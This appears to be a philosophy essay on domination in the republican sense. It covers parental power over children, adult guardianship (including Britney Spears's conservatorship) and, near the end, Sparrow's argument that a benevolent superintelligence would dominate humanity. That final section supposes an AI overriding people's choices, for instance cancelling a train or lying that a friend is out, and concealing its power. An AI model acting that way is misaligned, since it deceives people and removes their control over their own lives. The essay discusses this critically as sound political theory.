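This is a good argument against constant monitoring, but it does not rule out occasional review. A judge can hear a dispute about Irene, and a doctor can decide about a vaccine, without intruding on the family's daily life. The argument therefore supports leaving parents the powers that outsiders could control only by being in the room, such as the power to be sarcastic or withdraw affection. It does not support letting parents ban a former nanny, a power Gheaus would take away.

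### Is vulnerability part of intimacy?

*Republican Families?* adds that being close to someone may include being vulnerable to them. People who love each other can hurt each other by being unkind, criticising unfairly or ending the relationship. If so, even perfect, unnoticed monitoring could not make a child safe from her father without making them less close.

Humphries (2018), in *Intimacy, Autonomy and (Non) Domination*, argues that the vulnerability that matters for domination is the lack of effective recourse against unjust treatment, not the risk of being hurt. Suppose Alice loves Bryony and must choose between her and a job she has long wanted. Either choice will hurt, but only because Alice values both. Bryony would dominate Alice if Alice had no effective recourse, but in a healthy relationship she has some. She can object if Bryony tries emotional blackmail, and leave if that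 fails.

Humphries is right that the power to hurt someone's feelings is not enough for domination. A father who doesn't laugh at his daughter's jokes may hurt her, but that does not make him her master. However, the argument relies on adults being able to leave. Humphries says that a person who causes emotional damage cannot do it again unless the other person allows it, but a six-year-old cannot stop her father from doing it again.

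Gheaus's conclusion still holds for children, but mainly because they cannot leave. That makes the problem easier to reduce, since a child's ability to get away, at least for a while, depends partly on who else is available. Humphries similarly argues that a woman with an abusive partner would be much less vulnerable if she could leave without risking serious harm.

### How power can be justified and still regrettable

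Calling this power both justified and dominating seems contradictory. If the child's interest in closeness justifies leaving her father unwatched, his power seems to pass Gheaus's own test.

*Republican Families?* distinguishes two conditions more clearly. The child's interests must justify the power, and its holder must be unable to use it in ways that are bad for the child. A loving father's unwatched power can meet the first but not the second. Gheaus counts this as domination, for the same reason republicans object to the kindly master.

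She calls the remaining domination regrettable because everyone would have reason to remove it if they could do so without losing anything of value. A patient can be right both to take a drug with unpleasant side effects and to want a better one. Similarly, if someone finds a way for parents and children to be close with less unchecked power, parents ought to accept it. People who saw nothing wrong with the power would have no reason to look for such a way.

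Some liberals will see nothing wrong with a loving father having the power to hurt his daughter. Brennan and Lomasky, in *Against reviving republicanism*, doubt that the republican understanding of freedom improves on the liberal one. A liberal who shares their doubt can say that this power alone does not make the daughter less free, and that her vulnerability is an ordinary part of love rather than a flaw in it.

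Two girls have equally loving fathers, but one has an aunt nearby who would take her in if things went wrong at home, and the other has nobody. Most people would rather be the girl with the aunt, even if she never needs her aunt's help. Liberals can explain most of this preference by treating the aunt as insurance, since even loving fathers sometimes fall ill, drink or change. Republicans must add that the girl without an aunt would be worse off even if her father were certain never to change, which is harder to believe of a father than of a slave-owner. In practice, nobody can be certain which fathers will change, so both liberals and republicans have reason to want children to have someone like the aunt.

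Pettit's current position would make some of the remaining power less troubling. He says that dominating another person's choice may always be bad in one respect, but is clearly objectionable only when it affects basic liberties, the choices that matter most for living well in a given society. People need adequate rather than absolute security in these choices, and may need no protection from trivial penalties.

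On this view, republicans need not worry much about a father who chooses the Sunday walk. But Pettit counts associating with other people as a basic liberty. If fourteen-year-olds have basic liberties at all, Tess's freedom to spend Saturdays with Irene is probably one of them.

According to Brooks, no domination has to remain if parents stay within limits that citizens control. However, citizens can control only what someone can detect and correct. For example, they can require a father to feed his daughter but can do little about how he speaks to her while she eats.

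### Are good parents enough?

John Ferejohn also accepts that too much legal intervention in the home would damage closeness. According to Gheaus, Ferejohn's solution, in a 2001 article on Pettit, is to rely on parents' virtue. Parents who are benevolent and respond to moral reasons will not use their power arbitrarily, so perhaps nobody needs to check that power.

She objects that this expects too much of parents, given how many children are abused or neglected, or run away. It also relies on the goodwill of the powerful, which republicans do not accept as protection against domination.

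This second objection shows that virtue cannot remove domination. But Gheaus also leaves parents with some power that nobody else can check, and only their character protects the child from its misuse. Ferejohn is therefore right about this part of family life. He is wrong, though, to rely on virtue alone, because a child could have other adults to turn to if her parents' virtue fails.

Other adults can also influence parents without giving them orders. Pettit says that social norms and the prospect of disapproval are sometimes enough to stop the powerful from interfering, even without a law. This works only if other people are likely to find out about the interference. If a girl spends every Wednesday with another adult, her father has a reason not to be cruel to her, because that adult might find out.

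### The monopoly of care

A monopoly of care is a position in which one carer, or one couple, controls all the care a child can rely on. Gheaus, in *Children’s Vulnerability and Legitimate Authority Over Children*, bases her objection to it on the political philosopher Robert Goodin's account of dangerous dependency. Goodin thinks the risk of abuse becomes unacceptable when four things are true at once:

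1. One side has much more power than the other.
2. The weaker side has a vital need for something.
3. The stronger side has discretion over whether to provide it.
4. The weaker side cannot get it anywhere else.

The first three are hard to avoid in raising a child because children need care, adults must be able to give it even when a child resists, and closeness requires some discretion. The fourth is avoidable. It exists largely because the law lets parents exclude other adults from their child's life, even when the child benefits from knowing them. Pettit made a related point in 1996 when he described being the only doctor or police officer around as a resource that lets one person dominate another.

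Having two parents does not usually solve the problem. Many children live with one parent, or get nearly all their care from one. Parents who live together tend to share interests, so they may cover up for each other, and their child cannot easily leave one for the evening and go to the other.

Schools and child protection laws don't remove domination as long as parents can choose who cares for their child. In *Republican Families?*, Véronique Munoz-Dardé argues that neither the family nor the state should have all the power over a child, because each can limit the other. Gheaus agrees but adds that the sources of care must be separate. If a father can move his son to another school whenever a teacher becomes too close to him, he still controls the boy's access to teachers.

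### Godparents and compulsory day care

Under the smallest reform Gheaus proposes, parents could exclude other suitable adults from their child's life only for the child's sake. The state might license adults who are unlikely to harm children, which is easier than identifying who would make the best parent. A school-age girl could then spend Sunday morning at a museum with her teacher, or at church with her neighbour, even if her parents wanted her to play sports with them. A teenager in serious conflict with his parents could ask another adult for support, a bed, or help settling the dispute.

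This would not help children who know no such adult, so Gheaus also suggests secular godparents. Each child's godparent would live elsewhere and have a duty to provide care when the child needed it. Godparents would have a right to spend time with the child but not custody, so they could not overrule the parents about bedtime or school.

Gheaus would also make good day care compulsory. Children over one would regularly attend day care and then kindergarten, with enough trained staff who stay in their jobs. Schools would employ social workers whom children could turn to in an emergency. These places would have to be ready to look after a child temporarily if care at home broke down.

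Day care and godparents would protect children in different ways. A two-year-old cannot decide to go to her godmother's house, but someone at day care may notice that she is hungry or frightened. A twelve-year-old can also go to her godmother and ask for help. Gheaus calls this a temporary exit. The child can get away from her parents for a while without having to leave them for good or prove that they have abused her.

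Having somewhere else to go also makes a child's objections more effective. A father can ignore his son's complaint of unfair treatment if the boy has nowhere else to go, but he has more reason to listen if the boy can spend the night with his godfather, who may ask what happened.

### What this would change for Tess

Under these rules, Tess's father could end her Saturdays with Irene only by showing that they were bad for her. Tess would also be better off than if she only had the right to go to court. If she and her father quarrelled about Irene, she could stay with Irene that night without first suing him or asking the state to take her into care. He could still sulk when she came home, and Gheaus thinks this kind of power must remain. But Tess would depend less on his mood if she had somewhere else to go.

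Tess's father would also have less freedom to move away. Gheaus notes that the more people a child relies on outside the home, the more she loses when her family moves to another city, so parents may have to give up the right to decide this arbitrarily. Still, Irene should not be able to veto every move. If Tess's father lost his job and found a new one two hundred miles away, Tess would probably lose more by being poor than by seeing Irene less often. If he moved mainly to separate them, he would be using his right to move to get around the rule.

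Parents may be right that an adult is a bad influence. Gheaus replies that most of the adults whom parents would exclude are allowed to raise children, so society evidently doesn't consider their influence harmful. This reply is weak because she also argues that the standards for being allowed to raise a child are far too low. Besides, someone can be a good parent and still encourage a particular teenager to drink. It would be better to let parents object to a particular adult but require them to give evidence to somebody else.

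### Would the carers fight, or gang up?

More carers may mean more quarrels. Gheaus points out that divorced parents often go on raising their children together, even though they are probably more likely than most people to disagree. Society seems to think some conflict is better for a child than having one parent fewer. But those children usually know and love both parents already, so their case is a stronger argument for letting Tess keep Irene than for giving a child a new godparent.

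Keeping custody with the parents would prevent many disputes, since a godparent would have no say in most decisions, but it would not stop a parent from turning the child against the godparent. *Republican Families?* describes this problem in couples where one parent earns the money and the other looks after the children. After a separation, a court can order the mother to let the father visit, but it cannot control what the children hear about him at home. Tess's father could undermine Irene in the same way, though this would be harder with a fourteen-year-old who has known Irene for thirteen years than with a four-year-old who has only just met her godmother.

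The carers might also side with each other against the child. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) raises a similar problem about governments. For the people to be free from domination by their government, they must be powerful enough to resist it, but then they are also powerful enough to dominate any individual. Likewise, a group of adults powerful enough to resist a father is also powerful enough to dominate his daughter.

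Pettit answers this kind of argument by distinguishing a group that can interfere from people who might one day form such a group. He imagines someone entering a café full of hostile racists. They dominate the visitor if each knows that the others would back him in telling the visitor to leave. If they don't know that they would support one another, they do not yet have that power, although they might get it.

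By this standard, a father, his brother and their pastor may well jointly dominate a child if each knows the others will support whatever he decides, whereas a teacher, a neighbour and a father who barely know each other do not. So it matters who chooses the godparents. If parents pick their closest friends, as they usually do now, a child could have several carers and still have nobody to turn to.

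### Would children and parents be less close?

Some people might hold back from loving a child if they had to share her with other adults. Gheaus thinks this would be rare, because people can love several friends or siblings without loving any of them less. Children in extended families often become attached to several adults. Gheaus adds that the present rules discourage adults other than parents from becoming attached to a child, because a parent can end the relationship at any time. Irene took that risk with Tess, but others might reasonably decide not to.

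This answer is convincing where the child has a few adults who stay, but less convincing for day care if the staff change every few months. Gheaus wants low turnover for this reason. Without it, children would spend less time with their parents and would not gain another lasting relationship.

### What is the evidence on day care?

The case for day care in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* also depends on some empirical claims. The paper cites Jane Waldfogel's 2006 book *What Children Need* for the claims that children are safer on average in formal child care than at home, and that good enough care outside the family benefits them. It also cites work from 1996 and 2005 suggesting that children need one caring, dependable adult to become resilient.

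These studies are around twenty to thirty years old, and they are not enough to justify compulsory day care for everyone. Day care staff work in view of colleagues and go home after a shift, whereas parents also look after children at night and during illness. Day care's better safety record may therefore show that supervision and rest make adults safer, not that parents care less. This explanation would still support Gheaus's view that carers should not work alone and unseen.

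The benefits of day care also depend on its quality. A compulsory system would need good staff in every town, and it would take in children whose parents now choose to keep them at home. Those children might benefit more than others because some have bad parents, or less because some already have excellent care. A study of families who chose day care cannot show which is true.

The claim about one dependable adult does not show that a child needs several, since for most children a parent can be that adult. But having more carers improves the chance that at least one will be good. If each of a child's three carers had a one-in-ten chance of failing her, and their failures were unrelated, all three would fail her in one case in a thousand. Real failures are often related, though, because a neglectful parent may choose neglectful friends.

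The evidence better supports protecting children's existing good relationships than making every one-year-old attend day care. A state could start by ending parents' right to cut off people like Irene, and offer day care and godparents to families who wanted them. Gheaus would object that this leaves out the children who need help most, since a controlling parent would refuse both. But a state that made day care compulsory would need a way to deal with parents who refused, and taking their children away would usually do more harm than a missed year of day care.

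### Who would do it, and what would it cost parents?

Parents would lose a good deal of control, and some people might decide not to have children. Gheaus replies that people may also have become less willing to have children when the law stopped parents from hitting their children or sending them out to work. Nobody thinks this was a reason to keep child labour. If children have a right to more than one source of care, adults cannot remove that right by threatening not to have children. In return for giving up control, parents would get more time to themselves and know that somebody else would help if they couldn't cope.

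Finding enough godparents may be harder. Gheaus compares the task to finding homes for orphans, which society must do even though it is demanding. She suggests that money and other incentives could persuade enough people to help. But few children are orphans, while every child would need a godparent who stays for many years. Someone who signs up for the money may leave when a better job comes along, and forcing people to become godparents probably wouldn't make them loving.

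Gheaus leaves open whether there is a legitimate way to provide all this, though she thinks enough people might be happy to make a long commitment that takes less time than being a parent. Her smallest reform doesn't depend on the answer, because Tess already has someone who wants to see her and the law only has to stop her father from keeping them apart.

### Is non-domination still a test of wrongful power?

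If some domination is justified, parents can dominate their children without wronging them. *Republican Families?* considers the alternative, that non-domination is a strict constraint nobody may break for another good. Adults would then have to give up closeness with children, since they cannot have it without dominating them. Gheaus finds this very hard to accept and treats non-domination as one aim among several. Her position is softer than in her 2021 article, where she says republicans treat non-domination as a constraint on who may hold power. Even there, though, she lets other interests outweigh it.

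The softer position is more plausible, and children's other interests can sometimes outweigh freedom elsewhere too. In a comment under Justice Everywhere's *Having slaves and raising children*, Gheaus imagines a ten-year-old who would learn nothing more from playing beyond four hours a day. More play would be fun but would slightly delay her becoming autonomous. Few people would stop her playing just to make her independent a little sooner.

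But if other goods can outweigh non-domination, a slave-owner might try the same defence, saying that he and his slaves are close or that they are better fed than they would be elsewhere. Gheaus's post suggests a good answer. A kindly slave-owner who read Pettit could free his slaves without depriving them of anything they need from him, since he could go on feeding and befriending them. A mother who gave up her child to the state would usually make the child worse off, because she could not go on providing what the child needs from her.

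Anyone who wants to justify dominating power should have to show that the person under it needs something that nobody could provide with less power. A husband could not meet this standard by saying that marriage requires intimacy, because spouses can be close without the husband having legal authority over his wife. Many countries have taken away parents' right to hit their children, and families there are still close.

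Under the same standard, Tess's father may keep his power to be grumpy at breakfast, since nobody could take it away without making their home unbearable. But he may not keep the power to send Irene away, because he and Tess were close throughout the five years he never used it.

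## What does non-domination require when the person under guardianship is an adult?

Tess's father loses his legal power over her on her eighteenth birthday, whether or not she is ready. But a court can give someone similar power over an adult it judges unable to manage alone, such as a young man with an intellectual disability or a widow with dementia. Most American states call this guardianship, though California calls it conservatorship when the ward is an adult.

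Parents may keep some unchecked power because small children need closeness and somebody to decide almost everything for them. Neither reason applies as easily to adults. A daughter can be close to her widowed mother without any legal authority over her, and most adults who need help need it with only some decisions. If dominating power is acceptable only where nobody could meet the person's needs with less of it, many guardianships will fail the test.

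### How a court appoints a guardian

Procedures differ between American states, but a case usually begins when a relative, a hospital or a social services agency asks a court to appoint a guardian for an adult. The judge considers medical evidence, and sometimes a report from a court investigator, and decides whether the person can look after themselves and their money. If not, the judge appoints a relative, a paid professional or a public official. A guardian of the person can decide where the ward lives and what treatment the ward receives, and sometimes whom the ward sees. A guardian of the estate controls the ward's money. Judges can limit a guardian to particular decisions or give the guardian authority over nearly all of the ward's decisions.

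Guardians normally have to report to the court, often every year, and account for the money they spend. A judge can replace a guardian or restore the ward's rights. Otherwise the guardianship usually lasts until the ward dies. In law, a guardian is more like the Roman tutor, who had to produce accounts, than like a father.

These checks are often weaker in practice. An estimated 1.3 million American adults have guardians, but many states do not keep reliable counts. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and theft by guardians over two decades. It examined twenty closed cases in which guardians had taken $5.4 million from 158 people. The office hand-picked those cases, so they do not show how common theft is. But courts that do not know how many wards they have are unlikely to be checking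 on all of them.

English law assesses an adult's capacity separately for each decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, adults lack capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, "use or weigh" it, or communicate a choice. Other people may then make that decision in the person's best interests. A doctor or carer can often do this without going to court, so an adult can lose control of a decision without having a guardian.

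### Britney Spears's conservatorship

In February 2008, a Los Angeles court put the singer Britney Spears, then 26, under a temporary conservatorship after she had twice been in hospital for psychiatric treatment. The court made the conservatorship permanent later that year. Her father and a lawyer controlled her money, and her father also had power over her medical care and daily life. When she tried to hire her own lawyer, the court held that she lacked the capacity to do so and appointed one for her. Over the next decade she released four albums, toured, and performed in Las Vegas for four years.

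According to court records that *The New York Times* obtained, Spears told a court investigator in 2016 that she found the conservatorship oppressive and wanted it to end. The investigator concluded that the conservatorship was still in her best interests. In June 2021 she told the judge that her conservators would not let her have a contraceptive device removed, and that she had not known she could ask the court to end the arrangement. The judge let her choose her own lawyer in July, suspended her father in September and ended the conservatorship in November, without a new assessment of her capacity. Her father has maintained that he acted in her interests.

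Britney Spears's conservatorship had every safeguard that guardianship law normally offers, including a judge, a lawyer, an investigator and regular accounts. Her finances and career recovered, so a court that looked mainly at her well-being had some evidence that the conservatorship was working. Wards are often trapped this way, because both doing well and doing badly can look like reasons to continue the guardianship. On the control account of arbitrary power, her conservators dominated her for all thirteen years, however well they managed her money.

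### Adults with wishes of their own

Pettit's appeal to children's development cannot justify power over Spears, who was an adult with two children of her own. Nor can it justify power over a widow with dementia, who will probably find decisions harder next year, or over a man with a lifelong intellectual disability, for whom Locke had to make an exception.

Adults under guardianship have wishes, often long-standing ones. A widow may have gone to Mass every Sunday for seventy years. A man may know which job he likes and which of his relatives frightens him.

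In *Disability and Domination*, the philosopher Tom O'Shea argues that people can be dominated even when they cannot decide competently. A republican might object that they can't be, since Pettit's definition covers only choices that the person is in a position to make, but O'Shea distinguishes making a choice from making a competent one. In a 2012 English case, for example, a judge found that a woman with anorexia, known as E, lacked the capacity to refuse tube feeding. She was intelligent and articulate, and her refusal was clear and settled. Whether or not the ruling was right, she had made a choice that other people had the power to override.

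O'Shea accepts that a few people, such as some patients in a coma, may have no choices for anyone to dominate. Gheaus's definition would still cover them because it is based on interests.

Pettit restricts his theory to able-minded adults, but this may also exclude fewer people than it seems to. O'Shea, in *Civic Republican Disability Justice*, points out that Pettit expects these citizens to be able to take an informed part in shaping what the state does. If all adults without disabilities count as meeting that requirement, however little they know or care about politics, the standard must be low, and the great majority of people with mental illness or cognitive disabilities will meet it too.

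### The social worker who does nothing

Mental capacity laws often allow officials to intervene without requiring them to. O'Shea (2018), in *A Civic Republican Analysis of Mental Capacity Law*, imagines a social worker who begins to doubt whether an elderly woman can still decide where to live, but chooses not to pursue the matter, so the woman stays in her own home. But if she knows that the social worker could start a process that might end with her in a care home, she has good reason to try to please the social worker. O'Shea notes that she would have less reason to flatter anyone if the move were certain.

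The social worker's power is hard to review because she has not used it. A court can examine an order to move the woman, but there is nothing to appeal while the social worker is only considering one.

If she goes ahead, the law leaves her and her colleagues more room for judgement. Psychiatrists and lawyers disagree about whether a highly intelligent person with anorexia can "use or weigh" information about food. Even when the test is clear, assessors disagree about borderline cases, and people who know someone well can disagree about what is best for them. Courts settle some of these disputes but see only a tiny fraction of the decisions made under these laws. O'Shea also cites the legal scholar Genevra Richardson, who says judges interpret capacity flexibly to reach the result they prefer.

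He concedes that much of this discretion is useful. Rigid rules would fit individual lives badly, and most carers mean well. But even a carer who would never interfere cannot easily prove it to someone who depends on her.

Many adults with disabilities also face what O'Shea calls micro-domination, in which other people can impose decisions on them that are each too small to take to a court or tribunal but together shape their lives. He quotes Darby Penney, a former psychiatric patient, who said that most of the interference she met concerned things like when to eat, when to use the telephone and whom to spend time with. People in residential care have described being at the mercy of staff moods. A guardian's annual report to a judge is unlikely to mention any of this.

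### Should a diagnosis matter?

Laws have used different grounds to restrict adults' right to make their own decisions. *Supported Decision Making in South America* lists a person's diagnosis, the outcomes of their earlier decisions, and their skill at making decisions. English law tests that skill but also requires that an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain cause the inability to decide.

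O'Shea would drop the requirement of a diagnosis. Suppose two men cannot weigh the risks of an operation, one because he has bipolar disorder and the other because he is furious with his surgeon. English law lets doctors overrule only the first, though the two are deciding equally badly. O'Shea objects that a diagnosis exposes people to a power that others with the same abilities do not face. That power may make them cautious and deferential towards doctors and carers even if nobody ever overrules them. It also marks them as a lower class of citizen.

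This is a sound complaint about equality, but a purely functional test could leave more people open to interference. Without the diagnostic requirement, doctors might also be able to overrule the angry patient. By O'Shea's own account the functional test is vague, and requiring a diagnosis at least stops officials from using it on people who merely seem stubborn or foolish. Dropping that requirement would be safer if the law also narrowed the functional test, for instance by applying it only to decisions that risk serious harm.

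### Giving power away in advance

One of O'Shea's remedies is self-authorisation, in which people decide in advance who may overrule them and when. A man who has had manic episodes might write that his sister should make him take his heart medicine if he starts to feel invincible, but must otherwise leave him alone. He could also specify which signs show that he is losing capacity and who should assess him. His sister would then be acting on his instructions, with little discretion.

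Many people already do something similar. *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline* describes two alternatives to guardianship. A power of attorney lets people choose someone to decide for them, and an advance directive records what they want to happen.

Self-authorisation resembles Pettit's example of Andrea and the alcohol cupboard. Andrea can get her key back after a day, and a man with bipolar disorder can change his plan once he recovers and tell his sister if she went too far. But a woman who signs a plan in the early stages of dementia may never get that chance, because as her illness progresses, her sister gains more power over her and she loses the ability to withdraw it.

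O'Shea recognises that an old plan may not bind someone for ever, especially after her personality has changed, but he still thinks that deferring to her earlier judgement makes the power non-arbitrary. That conclusion is too hasty in cases of dementia. If she once asked never to live in a care home but now seems happy in one, somebody else has to decide whether the old instruction still counts. Advance planning is still much better than having a judge choose a stranger, but if she chooses her sister, for example, she will need an outsider to watch how her sister uses the plan. Advance planning also doesn't help people who have never had the capacity to make a plan.

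### Is a right to challenge decisions enough?

Republicans usually answer unchecked power with a right to challenge it. De Wispelaere and Casassas (2013), in *A life of one's own*, propose that disabled citizens should have rights to take part in social life, to contribute to their society and to contest the policies that affect them. The right to contest would be enforceable in court. A disabled man could challenge the assessment of his needs, the money he was allotted, or the quality of the help he received, and officials would have to give public reasons. De Wispelaere and Casassas expect officials to take more care if they know a court may review their work, and accept that many people would need an advocate to use the right.

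O'Shea thinks this is too weak. People can use such a right only if they notice that something is wrong and believe it is worth complaining, and institutions often teach them the opposite. He cites a US National Council on Disability report, which found many people with psychiatric disabilities stop protesting after years in a system that ignores their preferences. Even Spears, who had money and fame, did not know she could ask a court to release her.

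He also objects that a tribunal acts for people instead of letting them act. Those who complain still have to plead with professionals and get no practice in running their own affairs. He wants disabled people to have real power over the rules and to sit on the bodies that review decisions. Care home residents would have regular meetings where they could challenge local policies. Someone assessed as incapable could still exclude a particular parent or care worker from the process.

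Participation and a right to challenge solve different problems. A residents' meeting is much better than a court at changing the time of supper, but it is little use to a woman whose guardian is emptying her bank account, because she needs someone who can stop him this week. She may also disagree with the people who represent her. A former patient who sits on a tribunal may understand her better than a judge would, but he will still be making a decision about her. O'Shea accepts a role for complaints and courts, and in his later chapter he relies on review and redress to stop carers from abusing their power. His criticism shows only that a right to complain is not enough on its own.

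He also recommends an unconditional basic income, which would make it easier for disabled people to leave partners, relatives or employers who support them. That would help many people, but a guardian who controls the ward's money would control the basic income too.

### Article 12

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, poses the most direct challenge to adult guardianship. Article 12 gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to do things that count in law, such as signing a contract, marrying or refusing treatment. States must provide the support people need to exercise their legal capacity.

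In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention interpreted Article 12 as requiring states to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making, in which helpers assist an adult to decide but do not decide for the adult. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention* sets out the committee's definitions. Substitute decision-making removes a person's legal capacity, even if only for a single decision. It also lets someone appoint a representative against the person's will and bases decisions on the person's "objective best interests". Support must be voluntary, must respect the person's will and preferences, and may not depend on a test of mental capacity. This interpretation would also rule out O'Shea's functional test.

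In *The Right to Legal Agency*, Arstein-Kerslake and Flynn (2017) give a republican argument for Article 12. Using Lovett's account of domination, they imagine a disabled woman who can hire help from only one company. Her assistant knows her medicines and can drive her adapted van, but he steals small sums from her and sometimes frightens her. She keeps him because earlier assistants were so badly trained that she feared for her life. The law against theft constrains him only if she can use it. If the law recognises her legal capacity to press charges, she can at least threaten to do so, which puts an outside check on his power.

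This is a good reason not to take away someone's standing to complain, particularly when the guardian may be the thief. But pressing charges would leave her without an assistant. Arstein-Kerslake and Flynn therefore also want her to have a choice of care companies, control of the money that pays for her care, and friends outside the arrangement. These measures would make her less dependent on a single provider, and she would need them even if every court recognised her legal capacity.

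Arstein-Kerslake and Flynn also want Article 12 to reach everyday decisions. In another of their examples, a man in a group home wants to go to his own church, return to his old job and stay up to watch television. When the staff refuse, he stops eating. They argue that refusing food is an act with legal consequences, so the convention protects it and the state must support him. Protection that began only when he stopped eating would be inadequate, but they also think states should end forced institutional living altogether, which would deal with the problem much earlier.

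### Supporters in place of guardians

Supported decision-making is easiest to picture for someone who can discuss the options. A friend might explain a lease to a young man, go with him to see the flat, and leave the choice to him. In *Supported Decision-Making*, McCarthy and Howard ask how it could work for people who communicate very little. One of their examples is Charlie, an autistic boy who hardly speaks. His mother worries that when she interprets what he wants, she may replace his view with her own.

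McCarthy and Howard object to a 2007 American ruling on surgery for people with intellectual disabilities. It held that if patients had never had legal capacity, officials should follow their best interests and not their known wishes. McCarthy and Howard reply that such people have what they call an evaluative perspective, a stable pattern of attachments, interests and dislikes, even if they cannot explain it. They think that a supporter does not dominate a patient if the patient endorses the decision and can go on doing so. They set five conditions for this:

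1. The supporter can justify the decision publicly in terms of the patient's evaluative perspective.
2. The patient has a chance to contest both the decision and the supporter's authority.
3. Nobody can reasonably interpret the patient as contesting it.
4. The patient has regular chances to confirm the supporter.
5. The patient can reject a supporter without giving a reason.

The last condition would have changed Spears's life by letting her remove her father without persuading anyone that he had done wrong. The other conditions are harder to rely on, because a patient who has learned that protest is useless may look exactly like one who agrees. McCarthy and Howard therefore want doctors, advocates or social workers to question the supporter even if the patient does not. But they say these outsiders have some obligation to defer to the supporter's interpretation if the disagreement cannot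 be resolved. For someone like Charlie, that gives the supporter the final decision in the cases where a check matters most.

Some people would prefer supporters to add nothing of their own to a decision. The philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis compare a good supporter to an artificial leg, which helps its user run without choosing where to go. McCarthy and Howard answer that everyone makes decisions with other people, and that patients may want a friend who has opinions. *Conceptualising 'Undue Influence' in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities* gives the example of someone who asks a relative for help in deciding about a loan. Most people would think it poor support if the relative handed over the information and said nothing more. But more active help could also let the old paternalism continue under the name of support.

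### Rose's refusal

In *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, Barclay (2024) doubts that support can enable everyone to decide. She describes a woman she calls Rose, who was fifty and had a severe cognitive disability and painful, swollen legs. Rose was terrified of doctors, but after much encouragement she saw one, who diagnosed lymphoma. People close to her explained the illness and the treatment many times, but she refused treatment and said that her legs hurt because people kept shooting her in them. Her carers decided that she had received enough support and that they had to respect her decision, and she died of the cancer.

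Barclay objects to how the carers reached their decision. They treated Rose's refusal as binding, although she had little idea what she was refusing. Barclay does not claim that doctors should have forced treatment on Rose, which might have caused her unbearable distress. But she thinks a substitute decision-maker who considered Rose's whole situation, including her terror, would have shown more respect for the value of her life, even if they had still decided against treatment.

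Republicans can agree that somebody had to consider whether Rose would be better off with treatment, but they also have to ask who could check the person making that decision. A guardian who considers everything and then does as Rose wishes still has the power to decide. Much would depend on whether Rose had an advocate and whether the guardian had to explain the decision to someone independent.

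Supporters can dominate people too, and this may be harder to detect. Barclay gives the example of a parent who refuses a vaccine for her profoundly disabled son on the grounds that he does not believe in vaccination. He has probably never formed a view. If the law treats the refusal as his own, he has little basis for complaining about it later, because officially nobody overruled him. A guardian who refused the vaccine would at least be visibly responsible for the decision. When nobody can discover a person's wishes on a subject, it is safer to admit that someone else is deciding.

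### Who may overrule an adult, and for how long?

Recent reforms have mostly moved towards supporting adults in making their own decisions, without abolishing substitute decision-making. *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline* reports that nearly 40 US states recognise supported decision-making in legislation. In 2021 California gave wards the right to choose their own lawyers, and in 2022 it required judges to consider less restrictive alternatives before imposing a conservatorship. Spain abolished full guardianship of adults in 2021, though its courts can still appoint a representative in exceptional cases. In the Australian state of Victoria, a 2019 law requires substitute decision-makers to give effect to the person's will and preferences as far as practicable, unless this would cause serious harm.

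Victoria's rule fits republican ideas better than a general test of best interests, because it leaves the guardian little room to act on a private view of how the ward should live. Under it, a man could buy an ugly coat or spend every Saturday at the races, but the guardian could still stop him from signing away his house. "Serious harm" is vague, however, so the guardian should not decide what it covers when the ward objects.

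The law also has to make support available for long enough that the person can learn from it. *The Implications of Meno's Paradox for the Mental Capacity Act 2005* points out that the English Act requires people to help someone with a particular decision but creates no duty to keep helping afterwards. A man who needs a month's practice with a bank card before he can manage his own money may therefore never get that practice, and others will go on deciding for him because he has not learned.

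Guardianship orders could also expire. At present a ward who wants to be free usually has to ask a court, and may first have to find a lawyer, pay for an assessment and defy the person who controls her daily life. If an order lapsed after a year or two, the guardian would have to prove again, for each kind of decision, that the ward could not make it even with help. Repeating the full proof would waste time in cases of advanced dementia, where a short medical report might be enough. But Spears would not have had to discover that she could ask for her freedom, because her father would have had to explain to a judge every year or two why she could perform around the world but not choose her own lawyer.

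## Would a benevolent AI that looked after adults dominate them?

Britney Spears got her freedom back because a judge had power over her father. Suppose instead that a guardian looked after every adult in the world, meant well, and was so capable that no judge could remove it. Some people who worry about advanced AI think a guardian like this is the best they can hope for. In their terms, a superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field, and a friendly AI is a superintelligence that is well disposed towards people.

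In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that people living under a friendly AI would be unfree, however well it treated them. He takes his main image from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow is unsure whether superintelligence is coming, but he assumes it might be and asks what it would do to human freedom.

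### The pets of kind owners

Sparrow thinks a friendly AI would dominate people because it would meet all of Pettit's conditions for domination. It could interfere in their choices, nothing would force it to respect their interests or opinions when it did, and these would be choices that adults are able to make. In Sparrow's view, people would be in the same position as a dog with a kind owner, which may have the run of the house, but only for as long as the owner allows it.

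At forty, Tess might live in a city where a friendly AI runs the trains, the banks and the hospitals. She still visits Irene on Saturdays. The AI has never interfered, but if it decided that the visits were bad for her, it could cancel her train or tell her that Irene was out. Tess is in the same position as she was at fourteen, except that she will not grow out of it.

An AI that existed to look after people would be more like a parent or guardian than a pet owner. People keep dogs partly for their own enjoyment, and Sparrow calls a pet its owner's toy. The AI's better motives wouldn't prevent domination, because republicans ask what a master could do, not what he wants. Wards are nearly always weaker than their guardians, but a court stronger than both can give them some protection. Under a superintelligence, humanity would have no such court.

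Sparrow also applies the eyeball test. He expects people to pander to the AI, as dogs try to please whoever feeds them, and to struggle to make plans while worrying about how it will react. He treats the test partly as a guide to whether people feel dominated, but in Pettit's version what matters is whether they have good reason for fear or deference. Pettit adds that people can be dominated without knowing it, and may learn only afterwards that someone had power over them. A tactful AI might hide its power so well that nobody felt any need to please it, but by Pettit's standard people would be no freer as a result.

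### Is friendliness a safeguard?

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only in people's interests would still leave them unfree if they could not resist its power, just as a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. An AI that confiscated a smoker's cigarettes would also fail Pettit's version of interest-tracking, even if it was right about the smoker's health.

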